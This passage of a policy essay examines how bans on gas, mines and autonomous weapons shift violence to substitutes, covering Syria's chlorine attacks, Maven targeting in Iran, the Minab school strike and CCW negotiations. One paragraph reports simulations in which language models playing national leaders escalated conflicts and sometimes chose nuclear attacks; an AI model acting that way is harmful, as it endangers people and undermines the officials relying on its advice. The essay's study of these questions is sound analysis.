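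Incendiary bombs are an even weaker example of a substitute for gas. They burned down much of urban Japan and killed far more people than flamethrowers did, but air forces dropped them to destroy cities and industry, a purpose for which they already had high explosives. An air force with no inhibition about gas might have used it alongside incendiaries.

Where fire did replace gas, the victims gained little. In 1944 the Chemical Warfare Service's own journal called the flamethrower a "mercy killer" because soldiers had found bodies with hardly a burn and assumed that death was instant and painless. Van Wyck describes the tests that disproved this. Burns and heat killed many victims, but others could die from smoke, carbon monoxide or lack of oxygen. On Saipan a naval doctor examined four civilian women who had been hiding in a cave with Japanese soldiers. They had no external burns, but fumes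 from the fuel had damaged their lungs, an injury much like one from gas, although the law treated the two weapons differently.

States might have banned this substitute too. At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, Britain proposed a ban on making, storing and using incendiary weapons, including flamethrowers. Watts says the proposal reportedly had the support of every state there, but it lapsed when the conference failed. A country considering bans on two weapons that do the same job has good reason to negotiate the bans together.

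### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In Vietnam, American forces sprayed roughly 70 million litres of herbicide to strip the forest of cover and destroy crops, and they used thousands of tonnes of a tear gas called CS. The United States insisted at the time that neither counted as chemical warfare. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam among the wars in which countries refrained from chemical warfare although nobody could have retaliated, which is true only if herbicides and tear gas are excluded.

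American officials at first defended tear gas as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians, but troops soon used it to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers so that other weapons could hit them. Used this way, tear gas made bullets and bombs more effective rather than replacing them, as the diversion helps the bomber in the earlier example of complementary methods.

In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the Geneva Protocol covered these agents. The vote was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, and the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. When the United States ratified the protocol in 1975, President Ford gave up the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation around bases. He also gave up most military uses of tear gas, with exceptions such as rescuing downed pilots.

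There is little evidence that American commanders in Vietnam used tear gas because they wanted lethal gas and could not use it. The protocol more likely influenced which chemicals they thought they could defend in public. That may have spared many people from something deadlier, but it did not prevent a great deal of harm. Contamination from the herbicides lasted for decades after the war, so counting only the harm done before the ceasefire would miss much of it.

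### A ban defined by purpose

The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention tried to rule out such arguments by defining chemical weapons by their purpose instead of listing banned gases. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals.

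The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon once an army intends to attack people with it. The convention also covers poisons that haven't been invented yet. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly set out what inspectors should monitor, and attacking people with an unlisted chemical is still unlawful.

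The convention regulates tear gas directly, using the distinction between police and soldiers that Dunlap criticised. It treats herbicides more weakly, mentioning them only in the preamble, which notes that other agreements prohibit their use in war.

This wording is a strong defence against displacement from a banned poison to a new one, but it doesn't cover a move to fire or explosives, which injure mainly through heat and blast. Applying it also requires judging intentions. A listed nerve agent has hardly any peaceful use, so inspectors can count the barrels, but they cannot tell from a tank of chlorine what its owner will do with it.

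### Syria after the 2013 deal

On 21 August 2013 Syrian forces attacked Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, and British intelligence said at least 350. President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line" and was preparing air strikes. On 9 September he postponed them to try diplomacy, and five days later Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would disarm. Syria joined the convention that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

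By April 2014 there were reports of chlorine attacks in Hama province, and the OPCW set up a mission to investigate. The fullest count comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. Its report *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) reviewed 498 reported chemical attacks and found good evidence for 336. It attributes about 98 per cent of those to the government and the rest to Islamic State. By May 2020 GPPi had raised the total to 349.

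The deal did not stop chemical attacks. About 90 per cent of the 336 attacks came after Ghouta. There were roughly four a month in the eight months before Ghouta and a little over five a month from then until April 2018. Schneider and Lütkefend warn that reporting was poor in the early years, so the real frequency may not have risen.

The deal probably made chemical attacks less deadly. Chlorine accounted for at least 89 per cent of the attacks and is far less lethal than sarin. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 people killed directly by chlorine, though they treated more than 5,000 who were injured. If the deal prevented one more attack like Ghouta, and none of the chlorine attacks would have happened without the deal, the displacement rate measured in deaths would be 0.13 using the American figure for Ghouta and 0.54 using the British minimum. The rate would be lower if the deal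 prevented several such attacks, and above 1 if it prevented none. Counting injuries might also change the rate.

Chlorine is the clearest substitute in the history of the gas ban. Syria could keep it because it has ordinary uses such as treating water. Schneider and Lütkefend think its low death toll also suited the government, because attacks were less likely to make headlines abroad. The general purpose criterion made all of these attacks illegal, but it gave the OPCW no reason to remove the chlorine beforehand.

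The disarmament was also incomplete. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhoun killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government. The investigation ended that November, when Russia vetoed its renewal. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical programme, far more than Syria had declared.

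*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued soon after Ghouta that the attack was strengthening the stigma, because both sides denied using gas and Syria then joined the convention. The denials do suggest that the government thought admitting it would be harmful. But five more years of attacks show that a government can accept a norm in public and still break it regularly.

### Whether the deal led to more bombing

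Critics of the deal feared that the Syrian government would conclude it could kill people by any other means. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that gas had brought the United States and others to the point of acting when more than 100,000 casualties had not. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he suggests that the public had grown used to pictures of bombed civilians but not of gassed ones. A stigma against one weapon may make others seem more acceptable.

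The timing gives this fear some support. In December 2013, three months after the deal, government helicopters began dropping large numbers of barrel bombs, crude containers of explosives and scrap, on rebel-held Aleppo. But the government had been using barrel bombs since 2012, and the war was already extremely deadly. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted about 73,000 deaths in 2013, 76,000 in 2014 and 55,000 in 2015, including fighters. Deaths rose by about 4 per cent and then fell by more than a quarter, which does not look like a large shift from gas to bombs.

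Schneider and Lütkefend's evidence supports the same conclusion. The units that dropped chlorine also dropped conventional barrel bombs from the same helicopters, in one campaign to punish people in opposition areas. Explosives drove families into basements, and gas made the basements dangerous. Because the two weapons worked together, removing one would not necessarily increase the use of the other. If the deal had ended chlorine attacks as well, bombing might have become less effective at emptying towns.

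The deal could also have increased conventional killing by averting American air strikes and so leaving Syria's air force intact. If those strikes had destroyed many helicopters, Syria might have carried out fewer chemical and conventional attacks. But the strikes might have been as limited as the one after Khan Shaykhoun in 2017, when the United States hit a single airbase and chemical attacks continued. The United States, Britain and France struck again a week after Douma, and Schneider and Lütkefend record no confirmed chemical attack between Douma and January 2019. However, the last rebel-held town near Damascus had fallen by then, so the government also had less reason to use gas.

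The course of the war therefore explains the bombing better than the loss of sarin does. The government was short of ground troops, controlled the air and was fighting for its survival, so it would have had reasons to bomb towns with or without the deal. But the timing of the switch from sarin to chlorine and the government's incentives both suggest that the deal caused much of that switch.

### Chemicals in Ukraine

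The use of tear gas in combat, which was controversial in the Vietnam War, has returned in Ukraine, although both Russia and Ukraine belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In reports from November 2024 and February 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukrainian positions near the front contained CS tear gas. It had no mandate to say who had used it. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies it and accuses Ukraine of using chemicals itself.

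The United States said in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian chemical attacks were becoming more frequent and were now standard practice. Ukraine had counted about 9,000 attacks by then. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths directly to the chemicals.

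Three deaths is a tiny number in such a war, but the count leaves out the chemicals' main effect. According to the Dutch and American accounts, Russian troops use them to force soldiers out of their trenches and into the open, where drones and guns can kill them. Those deaths appear in the records as ordinary combat losses, so a mild agent can do more harm than its own casualty count suggests. A ban that kept it off the battlefield would also save some people from bullets and explosives, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

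Unlike the Americans in Vietnam, Russia cannot argue that tear gas lies outside the rule. The convention does not count chloropicrin as a riot-control agent, because the chemical is on one of its schedules. The clearer law has not prevented the attacks, but it has made it easier for other governments to condemn them and impose sanctions without first arguing about definitions. Russia has denied the attacks instead of defending them, which suggests that the clearer law matters at least a little.

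### Drugs that incapacitate

The exception for law enforcement remains the easiest way around the ban. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces filled the building with an airborne opioid, stormed it, and shot militants who were already unconscious. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drug.

Defenders of such drugs repeat Reed's argument. They say the militants had explosives, and an ordinary assault might have killed far more hostages. That is possible, and it is a serious objection to banning the drugs in every situation. But nobody can control the dose each person in a crowd breathes in, so a drug that puts one hostage to sleep may kill another. Armies could also claim to be developing and storing such drugs for policing and later use them in war, as American troops in Vietnam used a gas that police forces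 already had.

In December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10 that using airborne drugs of this kind, which act on the central nervous system, is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against the decision. It does not affect ordinary tear gas or the use of these drugs in hospitals. It narrows an exception left open by the general purpose criterion, but the states that opposed it may not consider themselves bound by that interpretation.

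## What would take the place of restricted military AI

Inspectors in Syria could not tell from a tank of chlorine how its owner would use it. Software is even harder to police, because an army can change what a weapon does without changing anything an inspector can see. Rebecca Crootof doubts that the bans on gas, mines and lasers are a good guide to military AI, and this difficulty is one reason to share her doubt.

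Still, an army barred from letting machines choose targets would have the same targets to hit, just as an army without mines has to hold the same ground. No treaty restricts autonomous weapons yet, so nobody can measure how much violence a restriction would shift to other weapons and tactics. But the wars in Ukraine and Iran show which substitutes armies already have and how much harm some of them can do.

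### How autonomy enters a weapon

Armies rarely go from a weapon that a person steers to one that hunts by itself in a single step. They hand tasks over to software one at a time. For a small attack drone, the stages look roughly like this:

| Task | What the software does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keeps the drone on course when it loses its satellite or radio signal | Finds a target and flies the attack |
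| Target recognition | Marks objects in the video that look like vehicles or people | Decides whether to attack any of them |
| Final approach | Follows the chosen target and steers into it | Picks the target |
| Choice of target | Finds a target within a set area and attacks it | Launches the drone and sets the area |

Only a drone that chooses its target without a person is an autonomous weapon system. Adding that step may take little extra engineering if the drone can already recognise a tank and steer into it, but making it reliable is much harder. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's accuracy can fall sharply in conditions missing from its training, as when software that learned to find targets in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

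Some weapons reached the last stage decades ago. Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, looks for enemy radars and crashes into them. It follows simple rules, so its behaviour is fairly predictable. Modern systems use neural networks, which are harder to predict. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu among the AI-enabled drones already in service, and say that the Lancet reportedly chooses some targets itself. They conclude that the time for discussing a full ban seems to be passing, because the major powers have committed themselves to these weapons. This fits Sean Watts's view that bans are easier before armies have bought a weapon in large numbers.

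### Identical weapons with different software

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside: the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly work out what goes on inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

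Even a perfect test would only show how the software worked on the day of the inspection. Two drones may be identical except that one is set to require human approval. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch between waiting for a person and acting alone, depending on the mission.

A ban on autonomous attacks would resemble the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade states to use gas but let them keep it. Rearming would be faster than with any of the older weapons, though, leaving other governments almost no time to object. Finland needs years to start making mines again, but an army whose lawful drones can already recognise and follow targets might need only a software update to let them attack on their own.

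### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want autonomy. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio, using video from its camera. Jammers drown out those signals and work best close to the targets they protect, so the pilot often loses contact in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

Jamming pushed armed groups in Burkina Faso towards victim-activated bombs. In Ukraine, it has increased demand for software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact with the drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. By her account, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones.

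Demand grew quickly after that. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, under a Pentagon contract. But Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped fewer than 1 per cent of them. These figures mostly concern navigation and the final approach, where a person still picks the target. They are evidence that jamming creates demand for autonomy, but weaker evidence that either army depends on weapons that choose their own targets.

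People who work on these drones see risks even in partial autonomy. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that an American strike on an Iranian school had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

### More drones with pilots

Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying some drones on a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can catch on trees, but the pilot sees a clear picture until impact. If a treaty restricted autonomy, armies would probably buy more of these drones. That shift would be fairly benign when pilots try to spare civilians, but it would not protect civilians from pilots who hunt them, as Russian pilots have done in Kherson.

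An army could also send more radio-controlled drones and accept that most will miss. Suppose it needs to hit 60 vehicles. If 75 per cent of drones with guidance software hit their targets, it needs 80 drones, and 20 miss. If only 15 per cent hit without the software, it needs 400, and 340 miss. If one miss in every 100 hurts a bystander, a figure invented for this example, the misses hurt 0.2 people on average with the software and 3.4 without it. A ban on the software would therefore lead to more bystanders being hurt, unless drones with the software also hurt more than 3.2 bystanders by steering into the wrong targets, or about one for every 19 vehicles hit.

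The result depends on how many stages the ban covers. A ban on software for the final approach would force the army to send the extra 320 drones or switch to cables. A ban that covered only the choice of target would leave that software lawful, so the army would have much less to replace. The narrower ban would also prevent less harm, because the pilot must still find each target and the army can attack only as fast as its pilots work.

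### Human approval at high speed

An army may prefer to keep its targeting software and add a person who approves each attack. Whether this reduces harm depends on how well the person checks the software's suggestions. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion more than it deserves. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears approval could become "a mere formality".

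The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested this on a large scale. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for sorting drone footage. By 2026 it combined radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare, commanders could use it to list and rank targets, choose a unit and weapons for each strike, and draw up new lists after reviewing the damage. In principle, officers reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike. On paper, then, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on such weapons would not have affected it.

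US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. That averages about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and 340 a day over the whole period. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small".

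But speed alone does not make checking impossible. Spending ten minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken one officer about 167 hours, or 21 officers one eight-hour shift. Planners had probably also picked many of the targets before the war began, when they had more time. If the checks were poor, the military's decisions about staffing and priorities were probably at least as much to blame as the speed of the software.

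### Accounts of the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iran had earlier reported at least 168.

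The Trump administration first blamed Iran without giving evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Israel's military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

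American officials at first put the mistake down to "human error in wartime", telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The school had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary assessment by Cooper's command found that intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. Klare notes, however, that according to the same assessment, the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

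In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven then recommended it for attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that some of Cooper's staff put too much confidence in the recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) reports that the sources also said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit a school.

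The UN mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the military site next door had hit it by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. US forces could have aimed at the building without knowing that they were attacking children, if they wrongly believed it was still military.

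These accounts are mostly compatible. An old record, a system that passed it on and officers who trusted the system could all have contributed. The main disagreement is over whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. They might have, because people working from the same records could have made the same mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a strike that US officials blamed on outdated maps. But a slower campaign would have given officers more time to notice that children were going in and out of the building. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so outsiders cannot settle the question.

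David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No account contradicts him. The strike therefore shows that requiring human approval does not always prevent very serious harm, although it remains uncertain how much the software was to blame. The strike cannot be used to estimate a displacement rate, because the US military was using Maven for its speed, not to replace a banned weapon.

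### Better and worse decision support

Decision-support systems are the most likely substitute for autonomous weapons among rich armies, because they perform many of the same tasks and fall outside many proposed definitions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software can influence a decision to kill without carrying it out, and so fall outside a rule written for weapons that act alone. The systems are also spreading. Israel has used two of its own, Gospel and Lavender, for years. According to the Washington Institute, the US command in the Middle East has reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia choose Houthi targets in Yemen, and has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

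Decision-support systems can also protect people. An American general credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made aircrews safer. Intelligence delivered that fast could also warn a crew that a school has opened on an old base. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. On his account, the safety of replacing autonomous weapons with decision support would depend a good deal on what armies ordered.

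Advice about strategy could do more damage than advice about single targets. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2024 in which five language models acted as national leaders and officials. All five tended to escalate conflicts at first, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Those models are now well out of date, and no real government had given them control of anything. Still, the results give reason to doubt that software is harmless just because it only makes recommendations.

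### When one company refuses

Suppliers can restrict military AI without a treaty, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. Its language model, Claude, had been part of Maven since late 2024. The company refused to work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US government barred it from serving the military. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

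*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government said in court that the military had used a model from another supplier, Grok from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data centre in the case, so it had a reason to stress how useful his model was to the military. The statement also does not establish whether Grok replaced Claude or was used alongside it.

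The dispute is the clearest example of displacement so far in military AI. One supplier set a limit, the military turned to others, and the work seems to have continued. The military switched quickly, which is a bad sign for restrictions that depend on a single company. It may have lost some time or quality in the switch, but nobody outside the military has measured that.

Suppliers do have some influence. The legal trade in mines nearly stopped because almost every exporter gave it up, and only a few companies make the most capable AI models. If all of them refused the same work, the Pentagon would have to build its own model or use a weaker one. But they are unlikely to all refuse, because each could win contracts by accepting work the others turned down.

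Anthropic refused to build autonomous weapons, but its limits also left a large gap. According to The Washington Institute, Claude was part of Maven during the war, so the company supplied software that helped officers choose thousands of targets. Most proposals for a treaty draw the line in about the same place as Anthropic did.

### Commercial parts and open models

A refusal works only if the customer needs the supplier. Much of what goes into a simple autonomous weapon is on general sale. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined this problem in February 2024. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, by Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge, concludes that the spread of autonomous weapons is inevitable, because the technology is available and gives some users an advantage. It sorts the weapons into three classes:

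| Class | What it is | Who can get it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made systems that use commercial technology | Almost anyone, including armed groups | Small for a single weapon, larger in great numbers |
| Military off the shelf | Finished systems sold by arms makers | Anyone with enough money | Moderate to high, especially in great numbers |
| Boutique | Very complex systems built for one purpose, such as attacking part of a rival's nuclear deterrent | For now, only the richest states | The most destabilising |

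Armed groups build home-made systems, like improvised mines, from ordinary goods that no treaty could remove from sale. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, similarly argues that AI in general is easier to obtain than most conventional weapons and can move from civilian to military use with little change. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to restrict than commercial parts, because developers who object to a military use cannot withdraw the models once people have copies.

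A group that can build an autonomous weapon may still not find it worth using. RUSI says that home-made autonomous weapons are often fragile, and that in both of the cheaper classes advanced conventional weapons still had an advantage in 2024. An insurgent who can fly a drone by hand has little reason to trust unreliable software with it. Jamming the drone's control signal can change that, as it has in Ukraine. A government that buys jammers to protect its troops may therefore push the groups it is fighting towards autonomy, even if the law bans it.

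### Cyber operations

An army that could no longer use autonomous weapons might also turn to hacking to achieve the same ends, but the evidence for this is weak. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, an attack Ukraine blamed on Russia. From October 2022, Russia attacked the same power system with missiles and drones and did much longer-lasting damage. If hacking had been a good substitute, Russia would have had less reason to use up missiles. Cyber operations may be able to do more now than these events suggest, because AI models have since become able to find software flaws by themselves.

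Hacking also cannot do many of the jobs that armies want autonomous weapons for. It may shut down a radar or a railway, but it will not stop a column of infantry. It is often more useful alongside other weapons, for instance to disable air defences just before drones arrive, and a ban on the drones would make that hacking less valuable. The exception is an attack on something like a power grid, where hacking could replace autonomous weapons and civilians would suffer either way.

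### Whether autonomy helps the weaker side

Some people argue that a ban would hurt weaker parties most, because cheap autonomy helps them. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* says that these weapons are militarily valuable because of their speed and large numbers. Removing operators should in theory make each system cheaper, so a small force could field enough of them to overwhelm large, expensive equipment. RUSI agrees that even simple systems can cause trouble for Western armies when used in large numbers.

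This argument partly fits Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and can save trained pilots' time by using drones that finish their own attacks. But Russia uses autonomy too. As with cluster munitions, a ban would hurt Ukraine only if it depended on the weapon more than Russia did, or if Russia ignored the ban. The argument applies least to armed groups, which could keep building their own weapons while governments that obeyed a treaty gave theirs up.

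The opposite argument is that advanced AI widens the stronger side's lead. Stratfor's *The Drivers and Constraints to the Proliferation of Autonomous Military AI Systems* (2024) expected global powers to drive development, with smaller and poorer countries benefiting less at first. Maven supports this argument, since the software is useful to a country with satellites, aircraft and thousands of missiles, and Iran had no way to match 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Paul Kahn's reasoning suggests that a side so badly outmatched may attack civilians.

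Iran's conduct gives this prediction only limited support. Iran has attacked oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz and used cluster munitions in Israel, but it has also kept striking American forces in the region, so it could still reach its enemy's soldiers. It also attacked tankers in the 1980s, long before Maven existed, because attacking oil shipments is a good way to put pressure on richer countries.

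RUSI's classes help explain why both arguments can be right. Cheap autonomy mostly helps forces that lack people and money, while boutique weapons and systems like Maven mostly help states that have plenty of both. A treaty that banned weapons that choose their own targets, but allowed decision support, would restrict some advanced weapons too. But rich armies could fall back on software, pilots and precision missiles, while a small state might have no substitute for the cheap drones it gave up. The treaty would then hurt the weaker side more, unless it also limited how strong states use systems like Maven.

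## How rules on military AI could limit displacement

Governments have until the end of 2028 to draft rules on autonomous weapons, and they have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding. The wording is still open, so negotiators can try to avoid the gaps that let armies get around the older bans.

### The decision in Geneva

The 128 members of the CCW ended their review conference on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members told their group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

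Under the CCW's consensus rule, a few opponents were enough to prevent a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should decide how its forces keep control of them. The source for his remarks is a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

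Those states could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did with mines. But South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks, and the countries whose armies own most of the weapons would probably not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

### What the draft text covers

The experts already have a text to build on. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, they agreed by consensus on a report listing elements for an instrument. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, prohibit some uses, require human judgement and control, and cover testing and accountability.

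The description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained shortly before the report's adoption that the experts had considered but not accepted wording based on a system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. The protocol on blinding lasers shows the weakness of such wording, since it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, a maker could say that it had designed a drone for surveillance, even if the drone could also attack by itself.

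The chair also explained that a weapon can fall outside the description if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it. It falls inside if they name only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack. This definition is based on function, so it still applies when a different device performs the same function. It closely resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention but does not require inspectors to judge intentions. Its drawback is that it also covers weapons that armies have owned for decades, such as Israel's Harpy.

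An earlier draft shows how detailed the rules could become. The December *Rolling text* (2025) by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) suggested that when a weapon acts on its own, states limit what types of target it can attack, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many attacks it can make. It also suggested that people be able to switch the weapon off in time, and that the weapon not be able to change its mission significantly without them.

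The final report is weaker than many governments wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France said the report lacked several elements, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission. These omissions are serious for displacement because a software update is the quickest way to turn a permitted drone into a restricted one. The United States said the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications, so the subject will probably return.

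### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes two tiers of rules. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and those that target people directly. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale.

A July 2026 draft of the experts' report prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it did not ban those that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed such a ban, covering weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the reasoning is similar. The ICRC finds it hard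 to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of these weapons.

The working paper also asked states to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how they are being used at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon instructed to attack the bus during that time might hit it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

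The two additions would support each other. If the rules only banned targeting people, an army could still tell its drones to attack cars and lorries, which would kill the people inside. Limiting targets to objects that are always military would rule out most of those attacks. It would also restrict armies considerably, because a house full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target but not a military object by nature, so they would have to attack it in some other way. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November decision for delaying the ban on weapons that target people. That ban may be the easiest part of the proposal to explain to the public.

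### A drone that asks for one second of approval

Suppose an army has drones that search an area, pick out vehicles they classify as enemy and show a picture of each to an operator, who has one second to approve the attack. Over a week, the drones pick out 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are military and 100 are civilian. Every approved attack hits its target. An operator with one second stops 10 of the 100 attacks on civilian vehicles, while one with thirty seconds and clear video stops 70.

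A ban on devices that attack without human action would not cover a drone that asks an operator to press a button before it attacks. If such drones would hit 100 civilian vehicles without the button and 90 with it, the displacement rate is 0.9, because the lawful substitute still causes 90% of the harm. A ban on devices capable of attacking without human action would cover the drone if its owner could switch off the request for approval, whatever the current setting. An army could respond by building drones that cannot attack without a signal from the operator, but it would have a strong reason to remove that restriction once jammers cut the signal.

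A rule on human control would be applied by checking whether the operator can really judge the target. If the rule led the army to allow thirty seconds per picture, the drones would hit 30 civilian vehicles. One operator would need about 8 hours and 20 minutes to check 1,000 pictures, instead of 17 minutes. That is little work over a week, but the delay would matter if hundreds of targets appeared at once or drove away before the thirty seconds were up.

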